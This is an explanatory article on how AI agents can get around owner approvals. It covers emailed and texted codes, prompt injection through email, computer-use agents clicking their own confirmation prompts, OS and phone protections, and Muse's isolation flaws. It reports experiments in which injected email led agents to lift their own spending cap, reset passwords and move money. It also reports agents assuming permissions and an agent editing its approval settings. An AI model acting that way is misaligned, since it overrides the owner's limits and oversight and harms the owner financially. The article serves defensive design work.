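The victim of a SIM swap may also notice that their phone has lost its signal, although someone at home on Wi-Fi might miss this, according to PhoneArena. When an agent reads a code, the phone works as usual and the code appears on it, so an alert owner could spot one they hadn't asked for. But an owner whose agent logs in to accounts all day gets used to unprompted codes, and one for a higher spending limit may look much like one for a grocery order.

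Outsiders can also exploit the agent's access. A thief who can't get past the carrier may be able to access the owner's texts through prompt injection of the agent. The carrier could do everything the FCC asks and still not prevent this, because the attack doesn't involve taking over the number.

For the wallet with the $10 cap, a texted code is better than an emailed one if the owner's texts go only to a phone that the agent can't use. The provider can't check that, but it controls how the registered number can be changed. If an emailed code is enough to change it, an agent that can read the owner's email doesn't need access to the owner's phone.

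## Codes sent to an inbox the agent can read

Email is the clearest example of an approval channel that an agent can reach, because owners grant the access themselves. An owner may give a personal agent access to their inbox from the start so that it can summarize messages or find a hotel booking, but services also send login codes and password resets to that inbox.

Password resets extend the problem to accounts that don't use codes. Suppose an owner gives an agent access to an inbox but withholds the password to a shop account. If the shop lets customers reset their passwords by email, the agent can set a new one. NIST's ban on emailed codes doesn't prevent this, because it exempts account recovery.

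Email also lets strangers write to the agent. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison explained that the danger comes from combining private data, text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. Email can supply all three. The inbox contains private data, including the owner's approval codes, anyone who knows the address can add text to it, and an agent that can send email can pass the data on.

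### Codes the agent should enter and codes it shouldn't

Some emailed codes are fine for an agent to use. If an owner asks an agent to move a dental appointment and the clinic's website emails a login code, the owner probably wants the agent to enter it. The clinic uses the code to keep strangers out of the account, and the owner has asked the agent to use it.

A code for raising a spending cap is different because the cap is meant to limit the agent. If the agent can enter the code, it can raise the cap itself, so the cap no longer restricts its spending.

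Both kinds of code can come from the same sender. Circle, the company behind the digital currency USDC, makes the wallet with the $10 cap. It emails a code when someone logs in to the wallet and, according to its page on spending policies, emails another to the same address to confirm a change of limits. An owner could reasonably let the agent enter the login code but want to enter every code for a new limit personally, yet an agent with access to the inbox can read both.

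The two differ in the owner's intention, which isn't written in the email. Circle knows that a code is for a new limit, but not who will read it. The email provider may know whether the owner or the agent's connection opened a message, but not what the owner asked the agent to do. The agent's maker can see the task, but has to guess a code's purpose from the wording around it.

It might help if services labeled the codes that only a person should enter, so that email providers could keep those messages from agents. Many companies would have to agree on the label, and someone other than the agent would have to enforce it. Circle's *Skill*, a file of instructions for agents that manage these wallets, already says that setting or resetting a limit needs a "human OTP", a one-time password that a person supplies. But this instruction works only if the agent follows it.

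Sorting codes by their official purpose would miss some that work as approvals. On a shopping site with a saved card, for example, the login may be the last check before a purchase, so a login code can in effect be an approval to spend money.

### What happened when researchers tried it

Breckenridge and colleagues tested whether a stranger could use this kind of access against the owner. They gave ten small-to-medium models, released between April and July 2026, an ordinary task each and put hostile text in the material the models had to read. The agents' instructions were to act only on the user's requests, and to stop and ask if a request conflicted with the user's limits. The researchers ran each model 50 times in each of three settings.

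In the wallet setting, agents running on seven of the ten models removed their own $10 cap at least once when asked to summarize email. In the shop setting, agents running on five of the ten reset the owner's Amazon password at least once, although they had no login details. In the third setting, agents running on seven of the ten reached the protected file described earlier. No attack succeeded against any Claude model in any setting.

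"At least once" can mean one run in 50 or all of them. The open models from Qwen and DeepSeek were much more vulnerable than the closed ones. The less advanced GPT and Gemini models usually failed in the wallet and file settings, while the more advanced ones mostly did not.

The main wallet and shop runs ended once the agent had removed the cap or reset the password, because going further would have moved real money. To check that an agent could go on to move the money, Breckenridge and colleagues let a DeepSeek agent finish one run in each setting. It paid out $1,000 from the wallet and bought a $500 camera from the shop.

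The shop figures are probably a little low. In 23 of the 500 shop runs, the agent reached a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. The researchers stopped these runs to respect Amazon's terms and counted them as failures for the attacker. They also used the same hostile text for all ten models in each setting, so an attack written for one model might have done better.

However, the wallet and shop agents ran on minimal test software, without the checks that a company may build around its model. In Muse, for example, the change would have gone through only if the Sentinel allowed it. The experiment shows that an emailed code can fail to stop an agent in realistic conditions, but not how likely that is for someone who uses Muse or Dots.

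### Circle's warning

Breckenridge and colleagues reported the wallet results to Circle, which added a warning to its documentation. The current text begins, "Never give an AI agent unrestricted access to your email account." Circle explains that anyone who can read the inbox can log in to the wallet and change its spending policies, and it tells owners to enter the code themselves.

An earlier version of the same page included most of this information but did not present it as a warning. It said that only the owner received the code by default, and that an agent with access to the inbox could log in on the owner's behalf and perform every wallet operation. A reader could easily have thought this described a feature.

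The new warning is an improvement, and putting it in the documentation has some merit because customers, unlike Circle, can see which agents have access to their inboxes. A warning also takes almost no work to add and takes effect the day Circle publishes it, whereas a new approval system would take months to build and would annoy people who don't connect their email to anything.

Breckenridge and colleagues object that it leaves the work to users. People may be tempted to give an agent broad access for convenience, even after a warning, and they can't easily work out everything it could do by combining its tools. An owner would have to notice that an email summary and a small wallet, each harmless alone, together let an agent set its own limits.

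People read a wallet's documentation when they set up the wallet, if at all. Someone who connects an inbox to an agent three months later, to get help with travel plans, has no reason to go back to it.

The word "unrestricted" could also mislead an owner, who might think that read-only access counts as restricted. In most respects it does, but an agent that can only read the inbox still gets the code. To protect the code, the restriction has to keep the agent from seeing messages from Circle.

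Circle still uses an emailed code to confirm a new limit, according to its documentation. The documentation also still gives a login procedure for scripts and AI agents that can't respond to prompts. That procedure requires a code from the inbox. If the owner supplies it, the agent gets a session that lasts 28 days but needs another code to raise its limit. An agent that can read the inbox can get both codes itself and raise its limit without the owner.

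### Would better models be enough?

The results for the Claude models suggest an objection. If some models already ignore hostile instructions, and more advanced ones generally do so better, owners could pick a resistant model and leave their email connected. They would keep the convenience, and thousands of services wouldn't have to rebuild their approval steps.

Breckenridge and colleagues advise people to use the latest models where possible. Resistance also protects things that no approval gate covers, such as private messages. However much a bank improves its gate, an agent could still forward its owner's medical letters.

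However, zero successes is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks. If an attack fails in all 50 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Pooling a model's 150 runs across the three settings lowers that limit to about 2%. The runs within each setting also repeated one fixed attack, so they measure how reliably a model resists that attack and don't show how it would do against a new one. Breckenridge and colleagues conclude that because new attacks keep appearing, model resistance "is not a solid foundation for security".

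Small failure rates matter more when there are many attempts. Touil (2026) reported in *Microsoft*, an article for the trade site SMTPedia, that Microsoft's email security product caught almost 10,000 emails containing attempted prompt injections in four weeks. Microsoft now quarantines such messages as phishing. If another 10,000 reached agents that followed the injected instructions one time in a thousand, ten attacks would succeed, which would be serious if each one emptied an account.

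Well-funded companies have struggled to protect their products from this. In August 2025, the browser maker Brave disclosed that hostile text on a web page could make Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, give away a login code from its user's email. Perplexity had released a fix before the disclosure, but Brave later found it incomplete. In a follow-up quoted by Willison, Brave described more flaws in Comet and other AI browsers and called injection "a systemic challenge" for them. Brave competes with Comet, and a flaw from 2025 is a poor guide to how Comet behaves today.

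The problem persists, though. In *ReLeak*, Touil (2026) reports that the security company Cato Networks found three ways an unopened email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, leak an organization's data. Microsoft has patched all three.

Meta trained Muse's model to be aware of prompt injection but chose not to depend on that awareness. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) writes that any agent of this kind will make mistakes and will sometimes be attacked through the data it reads, however strong the model. Meta therefore designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack. It offers up to $130,000 to anyone who demonstrates a successful prompt injection affecting a single user, which suggests that it expects some attacks to succeed.

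Another reply to the objection is that, although owners can choose a resistant model, Circle has to protect all its customers with the same gate, including those whose agents run on the models that failed most often.

An agent that resists strangers' instructions can still exceed its owner's limits. Suppose the owner asks for a $15 birthday present and the wallet's cap is $10. Even without any hostile text, an agent trying to finish the job could read the code, raise the cap and buy the present. It might even reason that the owner must have wanted this. The Claude models in the experiment resisted every attack, yet the Claude chatbot that Michael and Roesner tested inferred a permission its user hadn't given. Training a model to ignore strangers may not fix that kind of mistake.

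Whether it's reasonable to rely on the model depends on the stakes. For a wallet that can lose $70 in a week, a resistant model and an emailed code may be good enough, and many owners would reasonably prefer that to carrying another device. This is much harder to accept for an approval step that protects someone's savings, because the service would be relying on the behavior of a model it didn't choose and can't inspect.

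### What the products do with codes

Companies that make personal agents disagree about whether the agent should have the codes. They have tried several arrangements, and each leaves the agent able to do something.

| Arrangement | What happens to a code | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Muse's email connection, as launched | A filter removes it before Muse reads the message | Act in accounts where it's already logged in |
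| Dots | The dot enters it, with permission for one use or for all | Act in the account until the session ends |
| Grok Bot | The bot reads it from a connected inbox or its own | Act in the account, and sign up for new ones |
| 1Password for Agents | 1Password fills in codes that it stores, out of the agent's sight | Act in the account, and read any codes that arrive by email |
| A separate inbox for the agent | The owner's codes go to the owner's inbox | Use accounts registered to its own address |

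Muse's launch policy was the strictest. According to 凤凰网, Meta said that the software connecting Muse to email would filter out one-time codes, password reset links and login links, so that Muse couldn't use them to get into its owner's other accounts. The filter doesn't depend on the owner remembering a warning or the agent following a rule.

A filter like this has to recognize every code, which is hard because services use different formats. Circle's codes mix letters and numbers, so a filter that expected only digits could miss them. Other services send a button instead of a code. The filter also has to cover every way the agent can read the mail. Muse has a browser, and Sheasha writes that Muse can build its own connections to services that Meta doesn't support. If an owner logs in to an email account through the browser, a filter on the official connection may not apply.

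The filter is also inconvenient. An owner who asks Muse to check an airline booking may have to find the code and type it in, the same interruption a Dots user complained about in September.

OpenAI has since let dots enter emailed login codes with the owner's permission. 凤凰网 reports that one user asked whether the "always allow" option could apply to a single website and account instead of every login. An owner who is tired of approving codes for a grocery site shouldn't have to give up control over codes from a bank.

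OpenAI says the feature is for logins, and a code to raise a spending cap isn't strictly a login code. But both arrive by email, and the dot can read the inbox. An owner who lets a dot use both emailed codes and saved passwords has given it everything that many websites require, so one agent can supply what the website records as two factors.

Grok Bot was ahead of Dots here. It can read login codes in its owner's Gmail or Outlook, and it can have its own email address. In October, one user had it sign up for three AI services from its own address. It succeeded at Perplexity. It failed at Claude because the email contained only a login button, and the bot couldn't get the link behind it. ChatGPT accepted the registration, but the account stopped working within half an hour for unexplained reasons. Services can evidently still obstruct agents, though sometimes only by accident.

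### Filling in passwords the agent can't see

1Password instead lets the agent log in without giving it the password. The company launched 1Password for Agents on October 22 and is working with Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and the makers of Grok Bot, among others (1Password, 2026).

When the agent reaches a login page, it asks 1Password for access. The owner sees which login the agent wants and why, and can approve or refuse. If the owner approves, 1Password fills in the password or one-time code itself and removes it once the website has accepted the login (McNeal, 2026, *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access*).

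In the version for Claude, 1Password treats the agent's stated reason as untrusted and displays it as plain text, so the agent can't use it to imitate 1Password's own screens. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the form. If the login fails, 1Password clears the form before Claude looks again. To protect against fake login pages, 1Password fills a login only into a website that matches the one saved with it. It discards its copy of the login after nine hours at most. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes the integration as a beta for paying customers who use Claude's desktop app on a Mac.

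These measures protect the password well, because an attacker who takes control of the agent can't steal a password the agent never had, or use it later from another computer.

1Password does much less to protect the account once the agent is signed in. It says it accepts the risk that "the agent acts inside the signed-in session", and it leaves the agent's conduct there to the agent's maker. The nine-hour limit applies to 1Password's copy of the login, while the website controls how long the agent stays logged in. During that time, the agent can do whatever the website allows a logged-in customer to do.

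In *Population Two Arrives*, Kevin Gosschalk describes asking Muse to log in to his United Airlines account and book a flight. Muse told him that it had no direct connection to United, offered to use its browser and his login details instead, and then booked the flight. Gosschalk's company, Arkose Labs, sells protection against automated visitors, so he has an interest in making this sound alarming. Muse did what he asked, but an agent following somebody else's instructions could have used the same session just as easily.

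Checks on individual actions protect against this better than hiding the password. According to Mathrubhumi, Muse's Sentinel stops the agent when it tries to transfer money, complete a purchase or send an email. A service can also require a new approval before a serious action, as Circle does with its limits, provided the approval doesn't go to an inbox the agent reads. Shorter sessions also help a little. OpenAI shortens them for users who turn on Advanced Account Security, which also removes emailed codes, and lets those users end any session themselves.

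Letting an agent read the owner's inbox can also undo much of the benefit of using 1Password to keep secrets from the agent. The 1Password integration for Claude fills in saved logins, including the codes that 1Password generates for them, but it doesn't handle codes that arrive by email. An agent that can read the inbox sees those codes directly. If a website offers password resets by email, the agent could also set a new password, which it would then know.

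### Giving the agent its own inbox

The simplest way to keep codes from an agent is to give it its own email address. Muse can now have one, and Bell (2026) explains in *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* that owners can use it to pass on specific messages without giving the agent access to their whole inbox. For example, an owner can forward a hotel confirmation while the bank's codes stay in the owner's inbox.

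Letting an agent read login codes from an inbox does little harm when nobody intended those codes to restrain the agent. For example, Aikido, a security company, uses agents to test its customers' websites for weaknesses. Its *Handling Email Verification & Magic Links* tells customers to create a special email address and register a test account with it. The agent then watches that inbox and uses the login codes as they arrive.

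A separate inbox limits a personal agent more. The agent can't summarize its owner's inbox or notice an invitation the owner overlooked. Owners who get tired of forwarding messages one at a time may set up a rule that forwards everything, including the codes. Strangers who learn the agent's address can also write to it, so a separate inbox doesn't protect the agent from hostile text, even if it keeps the owner's codes out of reach.

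A compromise is to let the agent use the main inbox but lock the sensitive messages. Material Security sells companies a product that finds password resets, login links and confidential documents in employees' email and blanks them out. Employees must pass an additional identity check to see the original. Like Muse's filter, the product protects only the messages it recognizes as sensitive. The identity check also has to go somewhere the agent can't answer it.

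Circle's customers could do something similar today without buying anything. Circle sends its codes to whichever address the owner uses to log in, so an owner could register the wallet with an address whose inbox no agent can read. The agent could go on summarizing the main inbox, and the $10 cap would work as intended. However, Circle couldn't verify this setup, and the protection would fail if the owner opened the second inbox in a browser the agent also controls.

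## Agents that use the same device as the person supervising them

Some agents control their owner's computer or phone, not just a browser. The approval request and the answer then both pass through a device the agent can see and use.

### How an agent works a screen

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The agent's software sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as clicking a certain point or typing some text. The software passes the action to the operating system, waits for the screen to change, and repeats the process with a new screenshot. Many agents also read the accessibility tree, a list of the buttons and text on the screen that operating systems provide for blind people's screen readers.

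When a person presses a mouse button, the operating system turns the signal into an event and sends it to the program under the pointer. When an agent requests a click, the operating system sends the same kind of event. A wallet app therefore receives the click and its location, but no information about whether the person or the agent made it.

Windows marks input that comes from software, and a program can check for the mark with some extra work. But rejecting all marked input would shut out people who rely on voice control or remote support. The mark doesn't help on a cloud machine, because no physical mouse is connected to it. Websites can look for odd timing or suspiciously straight mouse movements, but this is little better than guessing.

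An agent that shares a screen with its supervisor can read and press the approval prompts that appear there. If a bank displays a box asking the owner to confirm a $200 payment, the agent's next screenshot includes the box and its "Confirm" button. The agent could press it without bad intentions, because it routinely clicks through cookie notices and update reminders while working, and an "Are you sure?" box looks much like those.

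### The trusted path

This prompt lacks what security engineers call a trusted path, a route between a person and the system that other software can't imitate. The US Department of Defense described it in its 1985 criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. Under those criteria, only the person or the trusted core of the system can open the path.

The person must be able to verify that an approval request comes from the system, and the system must be able to verify that the answer comes from the person. Pressing Ctrl+Alt+Delete before logging in to Windows addresses the first problem. Ordinary programs can't intercept that combination, so whoever presses it knows that the login screen that follows is genuine. The second problem is at least as pressing when an agent can click, because the agent could answer the request itself.

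### What Windows and macOS block

When a program asks for administrator rights, Windows by default dims the screen and shows the request on the secure desktop, a separate screen that only the operating system's own processes can draw on, read or send clicks to. An agent running as an ordinary program can start an installer, but it can't see the prompt that follows or press "Yes".

A program can still draw a convincing copy of the secure desktop's dimmed screen. According to Microsoft's documentation, clicking "Yes" on a copy gives the program no new rights, though a copy that asks for a password can collect it. A bigger limitation is that the secure desktop covers little besides administrator prompts. A bank's confirmation box, for example, appears on the ordinary desktop, where the agent works.

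Another limitation of the secure desktop is that it keeps out only software running inside Windows. Some agents control a virtual machine (a simulated computer) from the outside, by receiving its screen image and sending it mouse clicks. These agents can see and click on the secure desktop like anything else on the screen.

Since macOS Mojave in 2018, Apple has blocked software-generated clicks on many security prompts, such as those for granting an app access to private data. The security researcher Patrick Wardle bypassed an earlier version of these limits in 2018. In 2019 he bypassed Mojave's version by exploiting an exemption Apple had made for some older apps.

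The limits protect the prompt that gives an app control of the Mac, but once the owner has agreed, the app can send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app. This is Apple's own description of the permission in macOS 27.2, as reported by Hackett (2026) in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*. An owner who wants help with a spreadsheet therefore also has to give the agent access to the messages app and any codes that arrive there.

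In October, after complaints about Meta's Muse, Apple said it would flag AI apps' requests for data on Macs, according to Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026). MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026) describes a test version, released in November, that gives assistive technology its own permission and puts automation tools under a separate one. The owner chooses which apps those tools can use, so an agent could have access to Mail but not Messages, for example.

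The new version also displays a signal when an app uses this permission to control another, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Plans More Selective Mac App Permissions in macOS 27.3* (2026). For approvals, choosing which apps an agent may control matters more than the signal, which only helps if the owner is looking at the screen. But an agent allowed to control the browser can still use every website where the owner is logged in, even if the owner has blocked it from controlling Messages.

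### What phones block

An iPhone keeps each app in a sandbox, so one app can't normally read another's screen or press its buttons. Android is more open. An app with accessibility access can read and press things in other apps, and an app with notification access can read incoming messages. Google has added controls over several versions:

| Android control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
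|---|---|---|
| An app can block screenshots of its own windows | Seeing the app as a picture | Reading the same text through accessibility access |
| Restricted settings (Android 13) | Easy accessibility or notification access for apps from outside an app store | Apps from a store, and owners who lift the restriction |
| Sensitive parts of the screen (Android 14) | Reading by accessibility services that aren't tools for disabled people | Apps whose developers haven't marked anything |
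| Hidden codes (Android 15) | Reading codes through notification access | Codes that Android doesn't recognize, and exempt apps such as those for paired watches |

The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse read Signal messages and invented purchases, Reuters reports* (2026) describes tests of whether Muse could read messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Reuters ran the tests with Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. Muse read the messages on an Android phone through its notification permission, and on a Mac through Apple's accessibility and screenshot tools. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

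Signal encrypts messages while they travel between phones. Muse read them after they had arrived, so the encryption hadn't failed. A bank's encrypted approval message would be just as exposed, though Android 15 should hide a code in the notification if it recognizes one.

Accounts differ on whether owners had knowingly given Muse this access. BNN Bloomberg's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that one Meta employee found Muse could read Android notifications by default. Meta replied that Android users must opt in and Mac users must confirm twice, according to Ma's *‘This seems like an extreme privacy violation.’* (2026). Both accounts may be true, because Meta's employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one.

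The Mac case matters most for approvals because many people's texts appear on their Macs. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026), a single complaint in heated language, alleged in September that Muse had copied a user's messages to its cloud even after the user told it not to.

Apps can also protect themselves by blocking screenshots. Signal now blocks Apple's and Google's operating systems by default from taking screenshots of messages for their AI features (Starks, 2026, *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to 'existential threat'*). It took similar steps against Microsoft's operating system in 2025. An authenticator app could hide its codes in the same way. Hiding a "Confirm" button is less useful, because an agent that knows the app's layout may be able to press it without seeing it.

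### Buttons that software can't press

The strongest defense against an agent clicking to approve its own actions is a physical button that software can't press. To pay with an iPhone in a shop, the owner double-presses the side button, which is wired directly to the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects the phone's keys. Apple says that even software with full control of the operating system can't fake the press. Google did something similar in 2018 with the Pixel 3, whose side buttons are wired directly to a security chip.

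With a button like this, the agent can fill in the whole payment form but still has to wait for somebody to touch the phone. But the press doesn't prove what the person saw before pressing it. Ordinary software usually displays the amount and payee, so the screen needs protection as well as the button. The button also helps only if the service requires it, so it adds no protection when a bank accepts a click on its website as confirmation.

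### Two factors on one device

A bank that asks for a password and then texts a code assumes that the customer uses separate devices to enter the password and receive the code. That was reasonable when people banked on a computer and carried a phone that did little except call and text.

Dmitrienko, Liebchen and colleagues (2014), in *On the (In)Security of Mobile Two-Factor Authentication*, studied attacks in which the attacker controls both the computer and the phone. They got past the texted codes of four large banks and the login checks of Google, Dropbox, Twitter and Facebook. They also analyzed hundreds of malicious Android apps and found that criminals were already stealing codes from phones.

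Two years later, *How Anywhere Computing Just Killed Your Phone-Based Two-Factor Authentication* (Konoth, van der Veen and Bos, 2016) showed that an attacker who controlled only the browser on a person's computer could get the codes on their Android phone or iPhone, even though the phone was a separate device. The attack used features that share messages and apps between phones and computers so that people can switch between them.

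An agent running on its owner's Mac already has roughly the access that those attackers gained. The owner has given it the browser with the saved passwords, and the owner's text messages arrive on the same machine.

European law has a rule for this situation. The European Commission adopted technical standards for payment security in November 2017, and most of them have applied since September 2019. Article 9 requires banks and other payment companies to keep the factors independent, so that a breach of one doesn't make the others unreliable. It pays special attention to multi-purpose devices, such as a phone on which the customer both orders a payment and confirms it. (Another article requires a payment code to depend on the amount and the payee.)

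Article 9 doesn't ban using one phone for both. Payment companies must reduce the risk that comes from a compromised device, and their measures have to include:

- separate secure environments for the software on the device
- ways to check that nobody has altered the software or the device
- ways to limit the harm if somebody has.

The standards assume that the danger comes from a device somebody has broken into. An agent that the phone's owner installed and gave accessibility permission hasn't altered the banking app or the phone, so the bank's checks may find nothing wrong while the agent reads the code and presses the button. The general requirement of independence still seems to cover this case, since control of the phone gives the agent both factors, but the listed measures don't help a bank much in meeting it.

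A 2022 EU amendment to the standards changed how often customers must authenticate themselves when other companies' apps read their account data, but it did not change Article 9. In November 2025 the EU's institutions reached a provisional deal on a new Payment Services Regulation, which is due to replace the law behind the standards after a transition period. The European Banking Authority will then have to write new standards. The Commission's 2023 proposal for the regulation would let both factors be of the same kind, such as two things the customer knows, provided they stay fully independent. That would make independence even more important, so it would also matter more whether the new standards treat a permitted agent as a threat to it.

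### An agent built into the phone

In December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on a phone from ZTE's Nubia brand. The assistant came with the phone's own software and had system-level permission to simulate taps, so it didn't need the accessibility access that Android's controls restrict. It could compare prices across shopping apps or send a message while its owner did something else.

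Other companies reacted within days. Users reported that WeChat, the messaging and payment app, had logged them out, and that Alipay, Taobao and several banking apps displayed warnings or wouldn't work with the assistant. ByteDance first stopped the assistant from operating WeChat, then restricted its use in banking apps, payment apps and some games. The company said the assistant already handed control back to the owner for payments and identity checks.

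That handover is a rule about how the assistant behaves, though ByteDance may well have enforced it in software. A bank can't check it from its side, because taps made by another company's agent on the customer's phone look like the customer's own.

The apps could respond without identifying individual taps. An app can check for the assistant or the phone model and refuse to run, but this is crude because it also locks out owners who are tapping the screen themselves. The motive is also partly competitive, since WeChat's owner, Tencent, is a rival of ByteDance and has reason to keep ByteDance's agent from coming between it and its users.

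Some American companies have taken the same approach to Muse. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said the bank won't let agents access customers' accounts and act on their behalf, and Amazon doesn't let Muse shop on its site, according to Ma. Such a ban is hard to enforce against an agent that uses the customer's own computer, browser and login. Ma also reports that the network upgrades companies are making to keep agents out may be contributing to a recent surge in outages.

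### Giving the agent its own account or machine

The alternative is to let the agent click freely in a separate environment. In late 2025 Microsoft began testing agent workspaces in Windows 11, which give an agent its own Windows account and a desktop that runs alongside the owner's. The feature was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on.

Windows can distinguish the agent's clicks from the owner's because they come from different accounts. The agent can't press a button on the owner's desktop, and the system can record who took each action. The agent could still get access to folders such as Documents and Downloads, and Microsoft warned that hostile text in a file or an app could mislead the agent.

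Muse goes further and gives each owner a separate machine in Meta's cloud. Sheasha describes the setup as "two isolated security domains on one box". The agent, its tools and its files are in one domain, which Meta calls a cell, while the Sentinel and the stored passwords are outside it. An agent that gains full control inside the cell still has only the rights of an ordinary user on the machine around it.

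The Sentinel prompts the owner for approval only if no existing policy allows the action, according to SiliconANGLE. The owner answers in the Muse app or on the web, which connects directly to the cloud machine. If the owner uses an iPhone, the agent has no normal way to press the approval button.

Muse also has a Mac app, however. The technology writer John Gruber points out in *I'll Wait* (2026) that this app lets Muse operate the owner's computer, whereas the iPhone app runs in a sandbox. If the owner answers the Sentinel's requests on that Mac, the approval button may again be on a screen the agent can click, unless Meta has excluded its own app. Gruber wouldn't install Muse on his own Mac but might consider it on a spare one, which would again separate the agent from the device used for approvals.

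A separate machine protects the owner's device, but not the accounts that the owner and the agent share:

| What the agent might use | On the owner's own computer | On a separate machine |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts on the owner's screen | Can read and click them | Can't reach them |
| Texts that also appear on the owner's computer | Can read them | Can't reach them |
| An email account that the owner has connected | Can read it | Can read it |
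| A "Confirm" button on a bank's website | Can click it if the owner is logged in | Can click it if the agent is logged in |
| A side button wired to a security chip | Can't press it | Can't press it |

The wallet with the $10 cap belongs in the third row because an agent running on a separate, isolated computer can still raise the cap if it can read the inbox where Circle sends the code.

### How well Muse's walls have held

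In the weeks before Muse's launch, Meta's engineers found several flaws that could have let an instance of Muse escape its virtual machine, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). At least one could have exposed sensitive internal Meta databases. Staff worked nights and weekends to fix the flaws. An unnamed source at Meta complained that the company was releasing "half-baked protections" to avoid delaying the launch. Koebler adds that a security push before a big launch isn't unusual. Meta offers up to $300,000, its highest reward, for reporting a new escape.

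Outside researchers found more flaws after the launch. One could have let an attacker into a user's dedicated machine, with its emails and files, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in November researchers found a chain of flaws that could have let a single malicious web page expose private chats.

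These reports describe what an attacker could have done, and none describes a Muse agent approving its own actions. The barrier between the agent's cell and the Sentinel matters most for approvals, whereas the escapes Koebler describes crossed the barrier between the machine and Meta's own systems. Still, anyone who controls the whole machine presumably controls the Sentinel too. So many flaws in so few months are a reason to treat the separation as useful but breakable, and not to rely on it alone to protect someone's savings from an agent.

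One Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, according to The Next Web. If that happened, either the Sentinel didn't ask or an earlier permission covered the booking. But Muse also told employees about purchases that nobody had made, and Meta says many of the reported incidents were hallucinations. Without the booking record, it's hard to know whether the booking was real.

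### Approvals that hold across every route

Isolating an agent also fails if the agent can reach the controls. In 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that had let the agent edit the settings for which actions needed approval. Microsoft's code editor now asks the user before an agent changes such sensitive files. The company has since written that a control within an agent's reach "is just one tool call away from being bypassed". For an agent that manages cloud services, it moved control out of the model and into the software around it (Jaloza, 2026, *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*).

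Computer-use agents make this harder because they often have several ways to do the same thing. An agent might share a folder by clicking through a dialog, typing a command, running a script or calling the storage service's programming interface. An approval step in the dialog doesn't cover the other three routes. The agents that reached Breckenridge and colleagues' protected file got through a gap of this kind by using a second tool.

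Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, propose a way to make one decision hold across all of these routes. First, the people who run the system list every route by which the agent can cause each kind of effect, and show that every route on the list passes through a checkpoint. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The software translates the agent's request into a standard description that includes who is acting, what they want to do, to what, for whom and in what quantity.
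2. A policy allows or refuses the action on the basis of that description and the current state of the system. It ignores whether the request came from a click or a command.
3. If the policy allows it, the software issues a ticket that is good for one use, on one route.
4. Just before the action runs, the software checks everything again. If the folder now belongs to someone else, say, or the permission has expired, it blocks the action.
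5. The system that carried out the action returns a receipt. If the receipt goes missing, the software records the outcome as unknown, since the action may have happened.

Zhu and Wang tie the ticket to a route, even though the policy ignores the route, because two routes can fill in missing details differently. Suppose a dialog shares a folder for reading only, while a command shares it for reading and editing by default. An owner who approved read-only sharing through the dialog hasn't approved editing through the command. If the agent tries to use its ticket on another route, the software cancels the ticket and the agent has to ask again.

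The scheme also accounts for combinations of permissions. An agent that may read a confidential document on the screen and may separately send messages through a programming interface could use both permissions to leak the document. The software therefore labels what the agent has read and checks each new request against everything the agent has already done.

Zhu and Wang proved that these protections hold under stated assumptions, then tested an implementation on 60 routes, covering 12 kinds of effect through each of five interfaces. They ran 1,732 scenarios on each of two simulated setups. Of the 3,464 runs, the software let 960 go ahead directly and another 192 after the agent requested a new ticket, and it refused 2,312. A separate checking program found no errors in these runs. This is good evidence that the software follows the design, but the tests did not include anyone trying to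 trick a real agent on a real computer.

The scheme depends most on the list of routes being complete, because it protects only the routes on the list and doesn't look for others. A company that gives an agent a fixed set of tools can probably write such a list and keep it up to date. But on a home computer, every program the agent can open may be another route, and the owner can add one by installing an app.

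## What a separate approval channel requires

Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the agent controls its entire computer, rather than trying to close every route on it. They ask what must exist outside the agent's control before a service can rely on an approval. They prove a necessary and sufficient condition, so it rules out designs as well as suggesting them.

The method comes from research on online banking and internet voting. *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) shows when a person can communicate securely with a server through a computer that somebody else has taken over. An agent that controls its owner's computer puts the owner in the same position.

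### Parties and channels

Besides the person, the platform and the service, the model can include a trusted device, which the agent doesn't control. All communication between the person and the service goes through the platform or the trusted device. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the service is honest and carries out exactly the action the person approved.

The trusted device may be a phone, a hardware wallet (a small device that stores cryptocurrency keys), or a protected chip in the agent's own computer. The user could also approve actions in person at a bank branch, which the agent can't enter.

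Each channel runs in one direction, and there are four types:

| Channel | Can the agent read messages? | Can the agent forge messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes |
| Secure | No | No |

Anyone can read a message on an authentic channel, but only the stated sender could have sent it. A confidential channel accepts messages from anyone and lets only the intended recipient read them. The agent can delay or drop messages on all four types of channel, so no design can guarantee that a genuine approval gets through.

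A protocol starts with enrollment, when the service obtains a key for recognizing the person's approvals. After that, each approval produces a proof, which the service checks against the exact action. The model gives exact definitions of approval-binding and of the requirement that honest approvals succeed, which it calls completeness:

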